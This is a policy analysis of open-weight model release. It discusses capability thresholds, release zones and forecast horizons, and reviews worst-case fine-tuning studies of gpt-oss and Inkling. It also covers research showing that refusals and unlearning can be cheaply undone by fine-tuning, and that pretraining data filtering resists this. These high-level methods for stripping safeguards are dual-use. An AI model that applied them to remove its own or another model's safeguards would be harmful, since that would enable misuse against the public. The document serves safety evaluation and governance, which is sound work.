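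The invented model scores 48 as released and 57 after fine-tuning, and the threshold for hosted models is 60. Suppose the regulator lowers the threshold to 45 for open weights. The table shows the result of using the fine-tuned score, of lowering the threshold, and of doing both. It also includes a weaker model that scores 40 as released and 49 after fine-tuning.

| Rule | Model scoring 48, then 57 | Model scoring 40, then 49 |
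|---|---|---|
| As-released score against 60 | Below, by 12 | Below, by 20 |
| Fine-tuned score against 60 | Below, by 3 | Below, by 11 |
| As-released score against 45 | Above, by 3 | Below, by 5 |
| Fine-tuned score against 45 | Above, by 12 | Above, by 4 |

The two changes give different results for the stronger model when each is used alone. Its fine-tuned score is below the old threshold, so it passes under the first change. Its as-released score is above the new threshold, so it fails under the second. The weaker model is the better test of double counting because it passes under either change alone and fails only when the regulator applies both.

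The lower threshold and the fine-tuned score partly account for the same thing. Part of the case for the lower threshold is that more people can modify an open-weight model, and the fine-tuned score already includes the effect of modification. The wording adds to the problem. Tse and colleagues say that assessors should not judge open weights by the model as released, but they then express the lower threshold in terms of "(as-released)" capability. Taken literally, the threshold applies to the as-released score of 48, and a regulator who applied it to the fine-tuned score of 57 would be using it on a different kind of score.

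Fine-tuning adds nine points to the invented model's score, so a threshold of 45 for the model as released corresponds to 54 after fine-tuning. The model's fine-tuned score of 57 is three points over 54, just as its as-released score of 48 is three points over 45. Mistakenly comparing 57 with 45 puts the model over by 12, because it counts the nine points twice. The weaker model also gains nine points from fine-tuning, and its fine-tuned score of 49 is five points below 54.

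### When both changes are justified

The best argument for using both a fine-tuned score and a lower threshold is that they address different problems. The fine-tuned score accounts for elicitation that the as-released test left out. The lower threshold compensates for the loss of safeguards such as monitoring and account bans, which disappear on release, because the same capability is likely to do more harm without them.

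A simple calculation shows how this could justify a threshold of 45. Suppose expected harm doubles with every five points of capability, and the developer's controls prevent seven eighths of the harm a hosted model would otherwise cause. Losing those controls multiplies the harm by eight, which is three doublings, or 15 points. An open-weight model at 45 would then be as risky as a hosted one at 60. More generally, if the controls prevent a share p of the harm:

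open-weight threshold = 60 − 5 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − p))

If the controls prevent half the harm, the threshold falls to 55, and the hypothetical model's score of 57 still exceeds it. If they prevent only a quarter, the threshold falls to about 58, and the model passes. Whether the model passes therefore depends on how well hosted safeguards work. A regulator would have to estimate that anyway to justify allowing hosted models up to 60. None of the 15 points in the first case comes from fine-tuning, so comparing 57 with 45 would not count anything twice.

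This defence fails if the hosted score already reflects the safeguards. Tse and colleagues would assess a hosted model as the provider intends to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. If a filter blocks some dangerous answers during the test, it lowers the hosted model's score, and the 60 then refers to what gets past the filter. Testing the open-weight model without a filter raises its score, which already accounts for the loss of the filter. The regulator should lower the threshold only for protections that a test score misses, such as banning a customer after repeated attempts or fixing a weakness months later.

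A safety margin can also count the same uncertainty twice. Raman and colleagues want conservative thresholds partly because testers may fail to elicit everything a model can do. That is a good reason for a margin if the score comes from a quick test, but not if the regulator has already replaced the score with a forecast of what later teams could extract. It would be clearer to account for all doubts about elicitation in the score and all missing safeguards in the threshold, and to publish the number of points assigned to each.

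Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each factor. They weigh the setting, the actors and the capability against society's resilience (its capacity to withstand and recover from harm). An overall judgement lets a regulator take account of defences that a capability score leaves out, such as DNA suppliers that screen their orders. But it also makes double counting harder for outsiders to spot, because nobody has to state what each factor contributed.

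### Three release zones

A lower threshold need not mean a ban. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

- In the *green zone*, the developer can publish the weights. The remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable for modified versions as well as for the original.
- In the *yellow zone*, risks are tolerable only with further measures, and release is restricted or staged. The developer might give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
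- In the *red zone*, the model has crossed a red line for a specific danger, and the developer suspends or postpones release.

A regulator could use both of the invented thresholds as zone boundaries, with yellow starting at 45 and red at 60. A fine-tuned score of 57 would then put the model in yellow, and the developer could offer it through an API while waiting for better evidence. The weaker model, at 49, would also be in yellow, so a regulator who had counted fine-tuning twice would have delayed its release unnecessarily. That is a smaller mistake than banning the release, and the regulator can correct it later.

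A mistake in the other direction is harder to fix. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by others, such as hosting sites and defenders. The yellow zone therefore works only if the developer uses it before publishing the weights.

### How far ahead to look

Zhang's time horizon is the length of an attacker's project. A rule also needs to specify how long after release to count what people might do with the model, because an attacker could start a one-month project five years after the release.

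Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least 4-fold a year, through roughly 1.5-fold gains in hardware and 3-fold gains in efficiency.

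These rates don't measure the cost of fine-tuning one particular model, because a released model stays the same size. Someone working with it benefits from cheaper chips and better training methods, but not from savings that require switching to a newer, smaller model. Hardware gains alone give a cautious lower figure of 1.5-fold a year. The table applies four rates to a modification that costs $1 million today.

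| Yearly fall in cost | Years until it costs $50,000 | Years until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.4 | 17 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 4-fold | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.7 | 1.7 |

At the 4-fold rate, the modification would still cost more after two years than nearly all the plots in Oftedal's study, but after five years it would cost about $1,000, the upper limit of Zhang's lowest money tier. The calculation covers only computing. Specialist data and skilled labour may not get cheaper as quickly and could become the main obstacle. But if a team publishes the finished derivative, everyone else can immediately use it without paying to make it.

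Raman and colleagues recommend building falling costs into the safety margin, so that a threshold remains safe until the next recalibration. But recalibration comes too late for a model already published, so its margin has to last for the rule's whole horizon.

With an unlimited horizon, a rule would again judge a model by anything it could possibly be modified to do, since almost any modification eventually becomes cheap. It would be better to base the horizon on how long defenders need. If a model can find software flaws, defenders may need months to repair the most important systems, so a horizon of a year or two might be enough. If it can help with biological weapons, defences take longer to develop, so five years would be easier to justify.

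Testers can partly simulate the horizon by spending more now. If costs fall 4-fold a year, an actor with $50,000 in two years could buy what costs $800,000 today. Over a five-year horizon the equivalent is about $51 million, which few developers would spend on one test. If costs fall only 1.5-fold a year, the five-year equivalent is about $380,000. Extra money can't buy a method that nobody has invented yet, so a long horizon will always depend partly on a forecast.

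A developer that cannot make that forecast with any confidence has a reason to wait. Thinking Machines points out that a model withheld today may become less risky as defences improve, and that new evidence might later support publishing its weights. A developer that withholds a model can therefore look only a short way ahead and review the decision every six months or so, but before releasing one it needs to consider all the years in which the model could still do harm.

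## Tests in which developers fine-tuned their own models for harm before release

Few developers have reported worst-case fine-tuning, in which they fine-tune their own model for harm as someone who downloads it might. OpenAI published a detailed account when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines described a similar exercise for Inkling in July 2026.

### The attacker OpenAI simulated

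Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that these rates apply only to the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. They therefore simulated an attacker who knows machine learning, has good reinforcement learning systems, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

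That last condition makes sense, because someone who could build an equally good model would gain little from the release. But the budget alone doesn't guarantee that the attacker can't build one. OpenAI reports in the model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, well within seven figures. The main obstacles must be a lack of expertise and data, along with the cost of the failed experiments that come before a successful run. The attacker could also afford a good deal of extra training on top of the released weights, since a tenth of the original amount would cost about $420,000.

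The researchers had better tools than most attackers would, including the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, and covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far from OpenAI's threshold for that danger and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. They described their methods only in outline and did not release the modified copies.

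OpenAI calls the relevant capability threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful additional help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its hosted models, to be below High in both fields, so the researchers used o3 as a yardstick. For biology they tested a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and used that comparison to argue that the release would add little risk.

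### Biology scores rose, mostly without new biological skill

The researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, search the web more effectively and answer specialist biology questions. In early experiments, the model had trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training data for that skill. They then ran four internal tests.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning |
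|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Fixes for errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% for the higher of two baselines; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
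| TroubleshootingBench | Fixes for errors in procedures from experts' own unpublished work | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

Refusals had a large effect only on Gryphon Free Response, where the as-released model scored 0.0. The other three tests use mostly harmless questions, which the as-released model already answered. Across the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding web browsing. People with far less than the assumed budget can get both, since others can publish copies that don't refuse, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browser. Training on specialist data, which takes the most expertise to assemble, seems to have contributed less.

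The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower than o3 on the other three tests. A one-point lead means little, and o3 also ranks first on Tacit Knowledge in OpenAI's model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss instead of the near-final one.

The gap between the two models was smaller in outside tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further sets of questions, covering dangerous pathogens, laboratory methods, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. In a wider assessment that included longer design tasks and manual attempts to misuse the model, SecureBio still found gpt-oss weaker than o3 in reliability and depth. A cautious reading is that worst-case fine-tuning brought gpt-oss close to o3 in biology, though it remained weak on practical laboratory problems.

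Small tests make the size of that weakness hard to measure. The researchers compared models with experts on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. If a model answered 30% of them correctly, the 95% interval from sampling error alone would be roughly 18% to 42%, which includes the expert baseline of 36.4%. A low score on a test this short is some evidence that a model lacks the skill, but a small gap between the model and the experts could be due to chance.

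### Cyber scores barely moved

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. They trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 challenges, including high-school and university ones, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also used five simulated networks, in which a model must link several steps into a complete attack. They had no human scores for comparison but expected a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the puzzles.

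Fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. In the model card's results, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues say that models scored zero unless they had hints, which suggests that some succeeded with them, but OpenAI says in the model card that none succeeded even with hints. A test on which every model scores zero can't detect partial progress, so fine-tuning could have taken gpt-oss halfway through an attack without changing its score.

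The two changes that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding a browser, barely helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cyber tests. The fine-tuned copy didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, ignoring hints and dropping promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on similar tasks, which may be why training on 264 more puzzles made little difference.

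The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, had it choose the best of several possible next steps, and allowed it more attempts. None of these three approaches added more than four percentage points. These results are more informative than one failed method would be, though a single team did all of the work with one set of tools.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

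An attacker who fails can try again, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to their results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α (alpha) describes how much additional attempts help. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is below 1, later attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, so each adds less. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts.

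For a model that needs 367 attempts to reach 75% solved, α determines how many it needs to reach 50%. Going from 50% to 75% halves the share of failures, which requires k^α to double. With independent attempts, k also doubles, so the model would reach 50% after about 184 attempts. If α were 0.5, k would have to quadruple, and the model would reach 50% after about 92. Two models could therefore need the same number of attempts to reach 75% but differ greatly in how much an attacker could do with 100 attempts.

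The figure of 367 attempts is a projection, and the researchers call their method naive. OpenAI's standard procedure in the model card was 16 attempts per challenge. If the curve is based on that many, it extends to more than 20 times the number of attempts tested. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it could never solve 30% of them, its score would level off at 70% and never reach 75%. A better scaffold or more training could also reduce the number of attempts needed.

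How practical 367 attempts would be depends on the target. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code can run the program on a private machine and fail hundreds of times unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues think this many trials might be feasible there for well-resourced actors, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. If each attempt on a live network had a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed would be about 2.5%. The attacker also has to recognise success, which is easy in a puzzle where the goal is to find a hidden text but may be harder in a real network.

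### Methods the researchers did not exhaust

Wallace and colleagues accept that they may not have brought out everything the model could do. Their training sets were small and uneven. The cyber set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no real software flaws unknown to the software's makers.

Their scaffolds were also simple, mainly a browser or a command line. Other researchers had found that models do better at hacking when a scaffold keeps track of progress and delegates tasks to subagents. This matters most for the cyber result, because such a scaffold might help with the failures they observed, such as poor time management and abandoning good approaches. It casts less doubt on the biology result, where the model fell short at troubleshooting experiments.

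The third limit is that OpenAI did no additional pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns most of its facts. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. OpenAI's simulated attacker had the money for a sizeable attempt to put that knowledge back, so the test is incomplete even for that attacker.

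OpenAI reduced the biology data used to train gpt-oss but did not make the same reduction for o4-mini, a hosted model about as capable on general tests. Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals and expected it to do better than gpt-oss in biology, but it did about the same. They suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by adding biology data. The comparison varied only how much of the same datasets the models were trained on, so it is weak evidence about the documents OpenAI had filtered out as hazardous. The researchers say that restoring those documents might add more capability than further reinforcement learning.

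### What METR's review changed

OpenAI asked for outside criticism of the method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR. They received an early draft, details of the training data, and results from applying the same method to o4-mini. They also met the researchers for an hour. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. In response, it added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions a model could not have seen online. The review therefore strengthened the evidence from the two tests on which gpt-oss fell short of the experts.

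OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to run several attempts on every test and select the best. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little improvement from doing more, which is plausible given the results, but it means some tests were tried less thoroughly than others. The second was to leave ProtocolQA out of the assessment because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The third was to measure how far an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals, since an attacker might use both. OpenAI replied that the comparison would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions. That is a fair answer, but it also shows that the questions are far from what an attacker would ask.

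Of the 22 recommendations, 17 came from METR, which marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on further evaluations, and one of three requests for information. According to the table, OpenAI did not adopt the one safeguard METR proposed. METR classed five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed.

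OpenAI only partly addressed one request, which was for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High. It answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

The choice of threshold could change the result. The fine-tuned gpt-oss would pass the Tacit Knowledge test if the threshold were 63% and fail if it were 80%. METR notes that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, though it was also below the baseline on the new TroubleshootingBench. If High meant beating the experts on most tests, o3 might qualify, and being weaker than o3 would no longer be reassuring. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its threshold, but outsiders can see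 only that gpt-oss ranks near or below o3 and that OpenAI placed o3 below High, so they can't tell how close gpt-oss came to High.

METR also points out that the review did not consider what would happen if someone with more resources than the simulated attacker increased the model's dangerous abilities, whether on purpose or by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues recognise that ordinary scientific fine-tuning could make a model more dangerous as a side effect, but the budget they tested with is too small to represent a company that spends much more. This omission is serious for an open release because well-meaning teams may be the most likely to publish strong derivatives.

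The conditions of the review also limit what it can show. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. OpenAI also asked for recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, a deadline an attacker would not have. METR reviewed the method and did not give an opinion on the model's overall capabilities or on whether OpenAI should release it.

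### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines assessed Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, with its own tests, with outside testers, and with fine-tuning meant to bring out the worst the models could do. Its internal tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers measured the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Other tests used harmful requests, including some that involved software tools, and pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in 17 languages. The company says its models did about as well as other open-weight models on all of these tests.

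Four organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of self-harm. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. Apollo Research tested for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. This was a more direct outside check than METR's, since these organisations tested the model itself. However, only FAR.AI tested for the kind of capability that OpenAI had tried to increase in gpt-oss.

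Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a study in which the company trained copies of its model to stop refusing requests, as a way to estimate latent ability. The company found no substantial gain in these copies. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, but it then trained the model for biological and cyber skill.

The gpt-oss results also suggest a reason for caution about this finding, since removing refusals greatly changed the biology scores only on the test with openly dangerous questions. If most of Inkling's tests used harmless substitutes, the as-released model would already have answered them, and removing its refusals could hardly have raised its scores. The model card doesn't include scores for the copies without refusals, so readers can't check this or judge what the company counted as substantial. It does report that the as-released model scored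 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test with known jailbreaks. That is good evidence about casual misuse, but it doesn't show what a downloader could do after fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling would not materially add to the dangers posed by open-weight models already available. It acknowledged that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play. It recommended that businesses using the model add their own filters, but someone running a private copy to misuse it would leave them out.

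The company did not state what budget it assumed a misuser would have, which matters more for Inkling than it would for gpt-oss because Inkling is much larger. gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the full-precision version of Inkling needs 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to run, and a compressed version needs about 600 gigabytes of memory. A test that assumed a small budget might therefore miss what a professional team could do. Hardware is less of an obstacle for customers of Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, who can train Inkling on its machines.

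In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab announced a second-generation model that it called more capable across the board. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model would first be available only through Tinker, and the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. This order is better than publishing first, because a bad result could still stop the release. But a week is a short time to investigate a worrying result, and far too short to learn much from how Tinker customers modify the model.

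### How far the results apply to other teams

OpenAI says in the model card that it designed its biology tests to measure the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but that its cyber scores "likely represent lower bounds". Both sets of scores are likely lower bounds, because a failed attempt shows only what one team could not do with its data, tools and time.

Suppose the developer of the invented model, which scored 48 as released against a threshold of 60, runs its own worst-case fine-tuning and reaches 55. The test is useful because it shows that more than half of the apparent 12-point margin is gone. A score of 61 would have established that the model was over the threshold, but the developer can't conclude from a 55 that the model is under it. Another team can get further, as the outside team did when it reached 57.

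The 55 could still be a good estimate of what a weaker attacker could achieve. OpenAI's researchers knew gpt-oss better than any outsider and had some of the best training software in the world, so a criminal group with a few million dollars would probably have done worse in August 2025. For such a group at that date, the gpt-oss results are much better evidence than a test of the model as released, though they may overstate what the group could have done.

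These tests are less reliable for predicting what a team could do with resources OpenAI lacked. A biology company may have years of unpublished laboratory results, which could help a model with the practical problems that gpt-oss failed to solve. A security company may have a scaffold built for long hacking tasks. Either company could get more out of the model than OpenAI did without being better at training models in general.

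The results also become less reliable with time. Wallace and colleagues took the example solutions for their cyber training from a precursor of o3. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic had reported by April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. A team fine-tuning the same gpt-oss weights now could use far better examples than OpenAI had in 2025.

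## Experiments on how much modification adds and whether developers can limit it

OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested only their own models. Other researchers have modified dozens of open-weight models and published scores from before and after, which gives a better idea of how much modification can change a released model's score. If modification usually added only a point or two, testing the model as released would be good enough, and a stricter standard for open weights would require a lot of work for little gain in accuracy.

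### Refusals removed: the safety gap

The non-profit FAR.AI measured what happens when a model stops refusing and nothing else changes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested ten models from two open-weight families: Meta's Llama-3, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate that capability by multiplying two test results:

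effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models rarely refuse these questions because most are harmless, but a model that knows the answers probably knows more dangerous things too. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answers. The researchers measured dangerous capability indirectly because they knew of no benchmark of real weapons questions with expert answers, and because publishing one could be a security risk.

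The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. With their safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%, while their accuracy hardly changed. The increase therefore came entirely from removing refusals, and the models already contained the knowledge when Meta published them.

Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability would be 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, so the gap widened with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

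The gap widens partly because refusals hold the as-released figure near zero at every size while the models' knowledge grows. A regulator who tested only the as-released models would therefore have seen little difference between most of them.

The formula also makes the small models look more dangerous than they are. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. Correcting for guesses changes the smallest model's figure to 0.38 and the largest model's to 0.76, which is twice as high.

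Dombrowski and colleagues note that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern and the models had only ordinary safeguards. Their measure would also overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. One of their two ways of removing safeguards made answers to harmless questions noticeably worse, though less so in larger models. The other left them about as good as before, so an attacker doesn't have to accept a worse model.

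### Suppressed knowledge recovered

Some developers try to make a finished model forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning really removes the knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave them 65 versions of the model, including one that another team had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

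The table gives biology scores on WMDP for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods. The last column gives scores on a separate test of how well the model writes longer answers.

| Version | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best modification | Longer answers (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing suppressed | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
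| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The version made with Erasure of Language Memory scores about what guessing would, as if it had no knowledge of biology. The best prompt recovers 14 points, and modification recovers all of the lost performance. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. That is too little training to teach a model a branch of biology, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. These results therefore belong in the same category as the removal of refusals, because the extra training exposed an ability that earlier training had hidden.

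Nobody had suppressed the original model's ability in biology, and modification raised its score by only one point, less than the best prompt did. Brief modification like this seems to add a lot only when there is suppressed ability to recover.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of what a model can do than prompting alone, but the exceptions show that it can still underestimate. All 65 versions came from one fairly small model.

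The method could also help developers of hosted models. Che and colleagues tried to predict how each version would do against the prompt attack that worked best against it, using the results of four other attacks. When some of the four were modifications, the correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is modest, but developers could use such predictions to anticipate jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

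### Ability added

Research on adding ability goes back further. In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements that people had made to finished models through tools, prompts, scaffolds, better fine-tuning data, and ways of choosing among several answers. The gains were on different tests, so the researchers converted each into the extra training compute that would have achieved the same result:

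compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

An improvement's gain is the computing it would take to train an unimproved model to the same score, divided by the computing used to train the improved model. Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computing to train.

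The paper cites an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million. At that price, a fivefold increase in training would cost $250 million, while fine-tuning for one of these improvements would typically cost less than $500,000. Some of these made a model 100 times as expensive to run, but that matters little to someone who needs only a few answers.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments, and they could often calculate only a minimum gain. Most of the gains were specific to one kind of task, so a gain of 20 on a mathematics test is weak evidence of a gain in biology. The paper is good evidence that cheap improvements were common in 2023, but its figures do not show how many points a dangerous-capability score would rise.

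Developers now build many such improvements into their models before release, including reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training improves performance roughly as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute, with a range from 1-fold to 100-fold. The estimate comes from a few OpenAI and Anthropic models on mathematics and science tests, and Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no benefit. If a model had this training before release, its score at release already includes the gain. The 2023 figures may therefore overstate how much a downloader could still improve a current model, at least with the methods known then.

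In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge. The model initially solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles, and the attacker raised that to over 81%.

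Much of this gain came from persistence, since the model did better when it could try again, take more turns and revise its own instructions after a failure. Users of a hosted model could do the same until the provider noticed. Another method required changing the model itself: the researchers fine-tuned it on 33 of its own successful attempts, and it then did better on puzzles it had not trained on. This added ability only in a limited sense, because the model supplied all the examples. The test had only 36 puzzles from a contest for high-school students, so the exact gain is uncertain. The gains were greatest where the attacker could reset the target and start again.

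*CyberFactory* (2026) describes a clearer case of added ability. The researchers turned records of real software vulnerabilities into training exercises whose solutions a computer could check, and trained a Qwen 3.5 model on them. The model's single-attempt success rate on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. With the same scaffold, two other open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, scored 43.3% and 51.7%.

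A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had found that fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The two projects used different models and tests, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Training data may be one reason for the difference, since Wallace's team used contest puzzles and the CyberFactory team used flaws from real software. Anyone who had taken the gpt-oss result as typical of cyber fine-tuning would have badly underestimated the CyberFactory team's gains.

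### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because hidden knowledge is so easy to recover, a developer may do better to stop the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but differed in how much text about hazardous biology the researchers had removed from the training data.

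The researchers used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms. For the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. For a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

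O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP. That makes the smallest Llama's 55% in the safety-gap study less impressive. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

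The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text covering the missing biology. After up to 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. The best earlier defences, all added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that customises a filtered model for ordinary work is therefore unlikely to add the dangerous knowledge by accident.

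The filtered models could still use biological information supplied in the prompt, and they did well on a test of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a summary of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it. This argument is convincing when one paper settles the question, but less so when a project requires finding, understanding and combining dozens of papers. A model that reads well could help a novice do that even if it started with no knowledge of the subject. But human experts search the literature better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think models that know a subject may likewise search better than models that don't. If so, filtering would still make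 a model with a search tool less useful to an attacker.

### What it costs to undo filtering

Each 10,000-step fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the harder part. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Material about real weapons might be even harder to collect than WMDP's mostly harmless substitutes. Few lone attackers could manage this, but a small organisation might, and it could then publish the data or the modified model.

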